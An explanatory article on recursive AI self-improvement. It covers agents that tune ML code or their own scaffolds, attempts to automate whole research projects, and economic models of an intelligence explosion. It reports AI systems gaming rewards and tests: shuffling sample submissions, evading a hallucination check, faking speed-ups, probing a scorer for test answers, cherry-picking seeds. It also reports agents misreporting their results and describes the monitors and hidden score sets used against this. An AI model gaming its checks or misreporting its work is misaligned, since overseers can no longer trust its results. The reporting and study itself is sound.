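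The developers also tested the models on ten problems from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, where the goal was to match the published result. Frontis-MA1 matched seven, and the same model before training matched five. GPT-5.5 matched all ten, so any advantage Frontis-MA1 had over it in Kaggle competitions did not carry over to these problems. Ten problems are too few to measure the gap, and the scaffolds differed, but these results are what one would expect if the training mostly taught skills that help in Kaggle competitions.

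Some of the smaller models in early experiments learned to cheat. Kaggle-style tasks include a sample submission that shows the correct file format. On hard tasks, these models would shuffle the rows of this file and submit it, which earned a small reward without attempting the task. The developers then had another language model read each program before it ran. Programs flagged as cheating were not run and received a reward of −0.5.

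Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their system is better at optimizing solutions than at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Its tasks also leave out most of what goes into building a language model, including improving language models themselves.

### Improving the product and improving the improver

In this section, the improver is whatever proposes and selects the changes, and the product is whatever the score measures. Karpathy's agent improves the product, a small language model, and the next night the same agent starts again on the better model. It would also have improved the improver if its work had left the agent able to get more from the next hundred runs.

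The rate of progress in later rounds is a poor guide to whether a system has improved itself or only a measured target. Easy gains usually come first, so progress can slow even while the improver is getting better. A fairer test is to run the old and new improvers from the same starting point, on the same budget, and compare the results.

Training changed Frontis-MA1's parameters and made it a better improver. But people designed and ran that training, and Frontis-MA1 has not trained a successor. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) finds that some systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, but that none has shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

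The Darwin Gödel Machine is designed so that the agent being improved also makes the improvements. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead. The system begins with one coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, has the agent modify its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. The archive holds many working agents, not only the best one, because modifying a mediocre agent may eventually produce a good one.

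Changing an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at modifying itself. The system depends on that link. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, the benchmark of software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents changed only their scaffold, for example by giving themselves better tools for editing files. The parameters of the underlying language model stayed the same.

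The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and it did worse than the full system. Since the two versions differed in who did the modifying, this is evidence that the improver improved. However, no agent could change the parts of the improver that maintained the archive and chose parents. Later systems such as Hyperagents also allow changes to the modification procedure, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

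AIDE², which the company Weco announced in July 2026, separates the two roles again by putting one loop inside another. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) summarises Weco's account. The inner loop is a research agent that writes and tests code for machine learning and other optimization tasks, much as OpenMLE does. The outer loop rewrites that agent's code, including its prompts and its rules for choosing what to try next. It then tests the new version on a range of tasks and keeps it only if it beats the previous best. The outer loop ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. Each evaluation had a fixed dollar budget. Neither model's parameters changed.

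In eight days the outer loop took 100 steps and found seven successive improvements. The two best agents, AIDE47 and AIDE85, outperformed the agent that Weco's engineers had been tuning by hand for two years. They did so on benchmarks the loop had never used, including one in weather forecasting, so the gains didn't come only from fitting the practice tasks. AIDE85 had cut the length of its prompts 16-fold and used what it saved to make more attempts. Comparing eight days with two years somewhat overstates the loop's achievement, since the loop started from a working version of an agent that people had invented.

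Progress may have slowed well before the end. If the numbers in the names refer to steps, AIDE85 came 38 steps after AIDE47, yet its gain on MLE-Bench Lite was slightly smaller (0.042 versus 0.053). Both gains were statistically significant, but the difference between them could easily be noise.

Gaming the score is a greater danger in a nested loop, because an agent that cheats well looks like a better researcher and the outer loop will keep it. The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, lists cases from both systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine got around a check for hallucinations, and AIDE² produced speed-ups that weren't real. Weco's main defence was to show the inner agents one set of scores and select among them on another, hidden set, so that cheating on the visible scores gained an agent nothing. On KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU code that the loop had not trained on,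 the starting agent gamed the score 63% of the time, the hand-tuned agent 42% and AIDE85 34%. Nobody had told the loop to reduce cheating, but AIDE85's rate is still high for a system whose results people would like to trust.

The layout of the code can matter as much as the scoring. At AI Engineer (2026), Weco described an experiment in which agents worked with two versions of a fraud-detection program. One version passed the training and validation data to a single function. Over 18 runs, the agents' best programs contained 13 instances of information leaking from the validation data into the training. The other version kept the two datasets apart, and 18 runs produced no leaks.

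In a fairer test of the improver, Weco put AIDE47, an agent the system had produced, in charge of the outer loop. AIDE47 levelled off after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the original outer loop, but its final agents were not significantly better. On Weco's own scale, AIDE² reaches only the first level, a net gain over human engineers on a fixed budget. Weco does not claim to have reached the second level, "Ignition", which requires the improved agent to be a better improver than the one before it.

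Reaching the same quality in half the steps is still useful because it would halve the work in each later round, but it doesn't lead to runaway progress if the final quality stays the same. Quality may have plateaued because the outer loop could change only the scaffold. If the model sets a ceiling on quality, as *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* assumes, a better improver will only reach it sooner. The measurements may also have been too coarse to detect a small advantage, because noise in the inner loop's scores carries over into the outer loop. Repeating the test with an outer loop that could also retrain the model would help to distinguish these explanations, though each step would take far more compute than changing a few prompts.

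## How well machines carry out whole research projects

A research project requires more decisions than a scored task, where a system only has to find a change that raises the score. In the earlier example, the team that wants to show its model the cleanest text last has to decide whether the question is worth asking and make sure that the two models it compares differ only in the order of their training text. If the loss then falls by a surprising amount, a careful researcher first suspects a mistake, such as copies of the test text in the last batch of training data. If the gain is real but tiny, the team still has to decide whether to build on it, drop it or ask a different question. Researchers call skill at these decisions research judgement, or taste.

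Three experiments published in 2026 had machines do most or all of a research project. Lu, Lu and colleagues built a pipeline that turns a broad topic into a finished machine learning paper (*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two real papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on an open problem in AI safety (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

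| Experiment | What the machine had | What people had | Who judged | Did they know a machine did the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | From several hours to over 15 hours per paper | No matched human effort | Workshop reviewers | They knew that some papers were machine-written, but not which |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs | Months, and far more GPU time | Authors of the original papers | Yes |
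| Wen and colleagues | Nine agents for five days, 800 hours in total, about $18,000 | Two researchers for seven days | A scoring program | No reviewers |

### Finished papers and their reviewers

The company Sakana AI and several universities developed the pipeline, called The AI Scientist. A language model proposes research directions, each with a hypothesis and a plan for experiments, and searches the literature to discard ideas too close to published work. The system then writes an experiment script, runs it for up to an hour, and either repairs it or builds on it. This process has four stages: a working prototype, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which change or remove one component at a time to see which ones matter. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising script as the starting point for the next. Finally, the system writes the paper and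 adds citations.

The researchers submitted three of these papers to a 2025 workshop on negative results at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it, as they had arranged beforehand. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The acceptance was fair, but the workshop's standard was low. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so about two of every three average submissions would have been accepted. People also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit the papers. The researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

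Kirgis and colleagues doubt that blind review can measure research ability well in any case. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second try. A developer can also submit many cheap papers and report only the successes. (Lu and colleagues reported all three of theirs.)

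They therefore tried what they call a shadow evaluation, using the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS. The papers were not yet public, so no agent could have seen the answers. The first question was whether a chatbot's stable habits of behaviour can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question, and one of the original paper's authors then reviewed the result as if for a conference.

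The first paper got a 2 ("reject") on a scale from 1 to 6, and the second got a 1 ("strong reject"). In the second project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The reviewers may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers, because they knew that a machine had written the papers and had each spent months on their own approach to the same question. Some of the team also disclose that they were publicly sceptical of imminent recursive self-improvement. I doubt that either bias changed the verdicts. The agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished PDF, did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and both papers exceeded the page limit, for which NeurIPS can reject a paper without review.

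### Where the projects went wrong

The agents handled the engineering well, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it before the experiment had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in their scaffold. Their opening hypotheses were also reasonable, and both reviewers said the hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

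The problems began when the agents first tested those ideas. The agent on the first project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. The tests were small and mostly used artificial or hand-picked data, so a failure was weak evidence that the idea was wrong. The second agent then spent most of its remaining time strengthening the case that the detector couldn't be built.

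Both agents also made poor use of good criticism. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later named, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started again with a new approach, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. The design of the experiment may partly explain this, because the agents had to hand in a paper and had no option to report failure, which could have pushed them towards writing up a negative result.

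They did better at noticing wrong results. When a replication seemed to reverse the main finding of the second project, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. However, other tests show that newer models can still miss such errors. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited other models' output to so short a length that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

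Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold had caused the failures. This agent found a dataset with real changes to test its detector on, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper contained nothing new. The failures therefore aren't limited to one model or scaffold, though two questions and a handful of runs are a small sample.

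One of their side experiments bears directly on self-improvement. After some pilot runs failed, they gave the logs to Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, and asked it to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and replaced one rule of thumb with another, and none of this seemed to fix the underlying problems. To improve its own research methods, a system has to work out why a project failed, and Claude Fable 5 did that poorly here too.

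### Research with a score attached

Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, chose a problem where a program could judge success. In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model acts as teacher to a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The teacher makes mistakes, so a student that simply copies it learns the mistakes as well. The measure is the performance gap recovered,

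PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the teacher's accuracy, *c* is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct answers, and *s* is its accuracy with only the teacher's help. If the teacher scores 60%, a student with correct answers scores 80%, and the method under test gets the student to 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97, working in parallel and sharing findings and code through a forum.

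This is a large gain, but the comparison favors the agents. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. According to Anthropic, the agents also started from the human result and worked for "five further days". They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. An agent would change its answer to a single test question and learn the correct answer from whether the score went up or down. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

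On new data, the agents' best method worked on both mathematics and coding problems, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers also tried another of the top methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they applied it badly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to find them.

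Methods transferred better in a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and measured the results on public benchmarks. The strongest methods greatly reduced the faults they targeted. The best one stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

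Raw ability can't explain why agents did so well here and so badly in the shadow evaluation, since the weak-to-strong agents ran on an older model than the other two. The most likely reason is that they could use the score to judge some of their work. A PGR of 0.2 indicates that an approach is poor and that better ones may exist, and an agent can't raise it by adding a caveat. But people had chosen the problem, defined the measure and put a lot of work into removing shortcuts from the data. Even then, the agents found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and that they could run the coding solutions to see if they worked. The researchers had to notice that these scores were meaningless and confine the search to the chat data. They conclude that the bottleneck in such research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

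### Picking the idea to test

The same experiment shows a weakness in how agents choose ideas. When the nine agents picked their own directions, they soon converged on a few, such as training the student on its own predictions. A team whose agents each started with a different, deliberately vague direction improved faster and ended with a higher score. Progress was much slower when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work.

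Wen and colleagues conclude from this that, if good taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether a system needs taste or only enough variety. Some of their agents succeeded with approaches the researchers had expected to fail. The argument is reasonable for their problem, where each training run took less than two hours. It is much weaker for ideas that have to be tested on a large model, because trying them all would take too much compute.

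When experiments are expensive, it would help to predict their results. Jiaxin Wen, who led the weak-to-strong work, had studied this with other colleagues in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). Each question described two research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. The correct answers came from experiments in published papers rather than reviewers' opinions. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The resulting system answered 64.4% of the questions about language processing correctly, while 25 human experts answered 48.9% correctly, about the same as guessing. It reached 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, all from papers published after the base model's training data ended.

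General models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance even with the same search tool. So the skill came from specialised practice on a narrow task, which is what a narrow research system would need. The trained model was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas. But someone else had already thought of both ideas and chosen the benchmarks, so a system could excel at this test without being able to judge when to abandon a whole line of research.

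### A lasting gap or a skill that lags

Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, sees judgement as the main obstacle. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Yang says that people still decide which part of a system the AI should improve, and that machines are poor at evaluating their own results. "The real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification," Yang told *Spiegel*. Yang is unsure whether models will ever optimize themselves without people.

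Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind The AI Scientist, expects the gap to close. In the same article, he compares self-improving AI with image generation about ten years earlier, when the pictures were poor but the methods existed and only needed refining. He puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He has a stake in this forecast because he co-founded a company to build self-improving AI.

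The best evidence from current models is a trial in which the research group Epoch AI tested them on its own work and graded the output by hand against the standards it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports that none of six models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met an average of 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Somebody would still have to find and fix the rest. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The shadow evaluation found similar faults in models several releases older. Another Epoch report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), also answers "no",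 based on early evidence.

That persistence supports Yang, but the same trial also shows rapid progress. In February, an Epoch researcher tried to hand over parts of the job to AI, which failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues reported that the leading models met 65% of the requirements on a wider set of tasks, and Fable 5.2's score came only weeks later. The rounds aren't strictly comparable because Epoch changes the tasks between them. It dropped a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step. But AI succeeds first at clearly defined tasks, and a rising average can hide a lack of progress on the rest.

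Lu and colleagues measured a longer trend by running The AI Scientist with models released over about two years. An automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers written by newer models. On papers from 2025, this reviewer matched the balanced accuracy of human reviewers, which counts mistakes on good and bad papers equally. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, whereas human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment made that error 17% of the time. A reviewer this lenient may give higher scores for better writing and tidier experiments even when the research question is dull.

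The prediction study is stronger evidence for a lag, because training raised a model from chance to well above expert level on one part of research judgement. The training worked because published papers provide thousands of examples with known outcomes. Reviews of papers could provide similar training data. In the shadow evaluation, the AI reviews rejected weak drafts, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. But both final papers were bad, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

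Far fewer examples exist of decisions about which question to ask or when to give up on a project, because their results can take months to appear and papers seldom describe abandoned projects. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers record every dead end by default, which could fill part of that gap. On balance, the lag reading fits the evidence better for judgements with many recorded outcomes, but for the others the evidence doesn't yet favour either reading. The most direct test would be to repeat the shadow evaluation on fresh questions with each new generation of models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models, though they couldn't include Fable 5 as a researcher the first time because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

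They also don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research. If most gains come from improving results on well-chosen measures, people could keep choosing the measures while machines did nearly everything else. Progress could then speed up considerably before machines acquired much judgement.

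## When the feedback loop sustains itself

If machines could do all of this research, judgement included, progress would probably speed up when they took over, but it would not necessarily keep speeding up. Better systems do better research, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but later mathematical models of his argument produce one only under certain conditions.

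*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, uses a hypothetical case to show the two effects competing. One machine researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power a researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next halving takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. If those halvings instead take three papers and then four and a half, the first takes one and a half months and the second a little over one, so progress speeds up. The tipping point is where each halving takes exactly twice as many papers as the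 last.

### The growth equation

Most models of the loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Chan and colleagues write it as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*.

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same performance takes half the computation. *E* is research effort, meaning the effective amount of human and machine research labour. The left-hand side is the speed at which *A* rises. For simplicity, the equation leaves out the data and computing power that experiments need.

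The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes the return to adding researchers. If *λ* is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress. If *λ* is below 1, it produces less than that, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which turns the speed of progress into a growth rate:

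(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

If *β* is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time *A* doubles. A laboratory has to keep hiring to hold the growth rate steady.

Now suppose that machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling *A* lets the chips run twice as many machine researchers, so effort is proportional to efficiency, or *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

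(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = (*kA*)^*λ* / *A*^*β* = *k*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

If *λ* is larger than *β*, the exponent on *A* is positive, so the growth rate rises as *A* rises. The usual form of this condition is *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β* is the returns to research effort. If *r* equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if *r* is below 1, it falls.

The step *E* = *kA* is simplest if software gains make systems cheaper to run. Gains in training efficiency instead produce a more capable system for the same amount of training. Chan and colleagues assume that these gains also increase effort proportionally, but call the assumption "potentially questionable". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that a model in which *A* measures only the cost of running systems describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. Ord treats such a model as a kind of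 lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which are averages over three fields of AI research. Since *λ* − *β* = 0.39, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% (1/1.31) as long.

For the growth rate to rise tenfold, *A* has to double *n* times, where 2^(0.39*n*) = 10. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives *n* = 3.32/0.39, or about 8.5, which rounds up to nine. The length of the first doubling, 4.5 months, comes from estimates of how quickly software now improves training efficiency.

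| Doubling of *A* | Months it takes | Total months | Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 2.9 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 times |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 8.7 times |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

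The formula for a geometric series gives the same total, 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks.

The equation stops making sense soon afterwards, because if the doubling times kept shrinking by the same factor, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. The value of *λ*, 1.40, is also surprising. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues list duplicated work as something that would slow the loop. In the versions of the model that Ord describes, *λ* can't exceed 1. This matters because *r* determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference *λ* − *β* determines how quickly. With the same *r* but *λ* = 1, *β* would be 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

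In another respect, the example is conservative, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when a huge machine workforce takes over. Forethought guesses that such a jump might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the same arithmetic would give a further tenfold speed-up in about four months.

### Estimates of *r*

Nobody has yet seen fully automated research, but *r* also describes research by people. If *A* and *E* both grow steadily, the growth equation implies that *λ* times the growth rate of *E* equals *β* times the growth rate of *A*, so *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought applies this to algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so its estimate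 of *r* is 4. Forethought warns readers to be especially skeptical of this figure.

Estimates for a particular field use the number of researchers in it. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured effort by the number of different people who had published papers. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields. The table combines two of these estimates, as listed in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, with older Epoch AI estimates that Forethought used.

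| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range (90% or 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Not given |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | Not given |
| Linear programming, a standard type of optimization | 1.1 | Not given |
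| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but language models are the only field here whose whole range is above 1. The range for Ho and Whitfill's third field is 0.4 to 2.7. Few people work on these estimates. Eth and Davidson contributed to Chan and colleagues' survey, and both reports rely on figures that Epoch AI published, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

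The estimates may be too high because computing power grew very quickly over the same years. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments, or from ideas that help only large models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings big gains only when training uses a lot of computation. Forethought adds that each new scale of hardware may have made new easy improvements possible, and that these would run out if the hardware stopped growing.

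*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress runs at about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. If this dependence on scale were extreme, better algorithms would be useless without more chips, and a software-only loop would stall. The paper takes this worry seriously but replies that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because their employers were moving to larger scales. A machine told to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for different algorithms.

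Other considerations raise *r*. Most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better scaffolds. They also count greater capability only as more researchers of the same quality, though one brilliant researcher may do what any number of mediocre ones can't. Forethought thinks each of these omissions could plausibly double *r*, so its initial best guess is 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the hardware would be fixed. These adjustments are rough judgements, and the final range includes values above and below the threshold.

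Software could improve a lot in the first year even if *r* is below the threshold. If efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation and *r* is 0.7, Forethought calculates that the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. If *r* is 3, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

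### A loop is as strong as the product of its links

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that effort rises exactly in step with efficiency. Instead, they trace a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable systems, which add to research effort, which produces better algorithms. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%.

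Let *b* be the rise in capability from 1% more efficiency, and *a* the rise in research effort from 1% more capability. A 1% gain in efficiency then adds *a* × *b* per cent to effort. Through effort it raises the speed of progress by *λab* per cent, and it also changes the speed by 1 − *β* per cent directly, because of what has already been discovered. Progress accelerates if these add up to more than 1%, which works out as

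*r* × *a* × *b* > 1.

In Chan and colleagues' model, full automation is the special case where *a* × *b* = 1. If *r* is 1.4 and *b* is 1, but a 1% gain in capability adds only half a per cent to research effort (*a* = 0.5), then *r* × *a* × *b* is 0.7 and the loop fades. That could easily happen while people still do much of the work, and on Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures the product is still below 1 today. The scale used to measure capability doesn't affect the product, because changing it raises either *a* or *b* and lowers the other by the same factor.

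The links in the feedback loop can weaken over time. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and machines are good at improving only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's computation to zero, the other still uses its half, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period in which the condition for a self-sustaining loop holds for a while and then fails. An algorithm close to its natural limit has the same effect. For example, a GPU kernel that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum can only become twice as fast. This is a reason for caution about the measured gains described earlier, because many of them came from kernels and numerical settings.

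Separate loops can also support each other. Revenue from capable systems pays for more chips, which make the next systems more capable. This loop is slower and lies outside the software-only scenario, but combined with it, a software loop somewhat below the threshold could still produce accelerating progress.

### Efficiency and capability

In the growth equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model treats research as a large set of tasks, all needed to some degree. Capability is the share of these tasks that machines can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computation does on the automated tasks, so doing one of them better counts as a gain in efficiency.

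If only efficiency improves, the tasks that resist automation limit the overall pace, which economists call the Baumol effect. For example, people might still have to do a tenth of the work, with no amount of other work able to make up for a lack of it. Even with unlimited free machine labour for the rest, research could then go only ten times as fast as before, because all the researchers would move to that tenth. This limit depends heavily on how well one kind of work can substitute for another. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution, research could go about 370 times as fast with people still doing a tenth of the work.

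If only capability improves, machines can do more kinds of task but the amount of machine labour stays the same, so a laboratory spreads its computation more thinly over more tasks. Progress can keep accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Each has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. The share of tasks left to people has to keep shrinking but never has to reach zero, so an explosion in this model doesn't require full automation.

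Tadepalli estimates that efficiency, the work done per unit of computation, grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so measuring capability takes more steps. The evaluation organisation METR publishes models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier study attributed 46% of the growth to software. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

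Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

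The capability estimate is probably too optimistic about research judgement, because it assumes that a machine can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Deciding to abandon a project may take a good researcher only an hour, but agents in the experiments described earlier did this badly while handling days of engineering well. A few such decisions could hold up a project long after machines had mastered much longer tasks. The counterargument is that these tasks would slow the loop only until they were automated too. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks, but they know of no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

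### Experiment compute

A million machine researchers on a fixed stock of chips would have to share the computation left for testing their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this experiment compute to the growth equation as a second input to research effort. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments.

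If *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce compute, and progress accelerates when *r* exceeds 1, as before. If *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many machines work on it. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances, in which case a constant number of people could set one off without machines. In the borderline case where *σ* is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if *r* × (1 − *γ*) exceeds 1, where *γ* (gamma) is the weight of compute in research. With an *r* of 1.4 and a moderate *γ* of 0.3, the product is 0.98, just below the threshold.

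Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily towards compute, that suggests compute and researchers are good substitutes. This calculation gave a *σ* of 2.58, which would allow the loop to sustain itself.

They then tried a version in which the ingredient is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. The largest models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even as computation got cheaper. This version gave a *σ* of −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that extra thinking is worthless without extra experiments.

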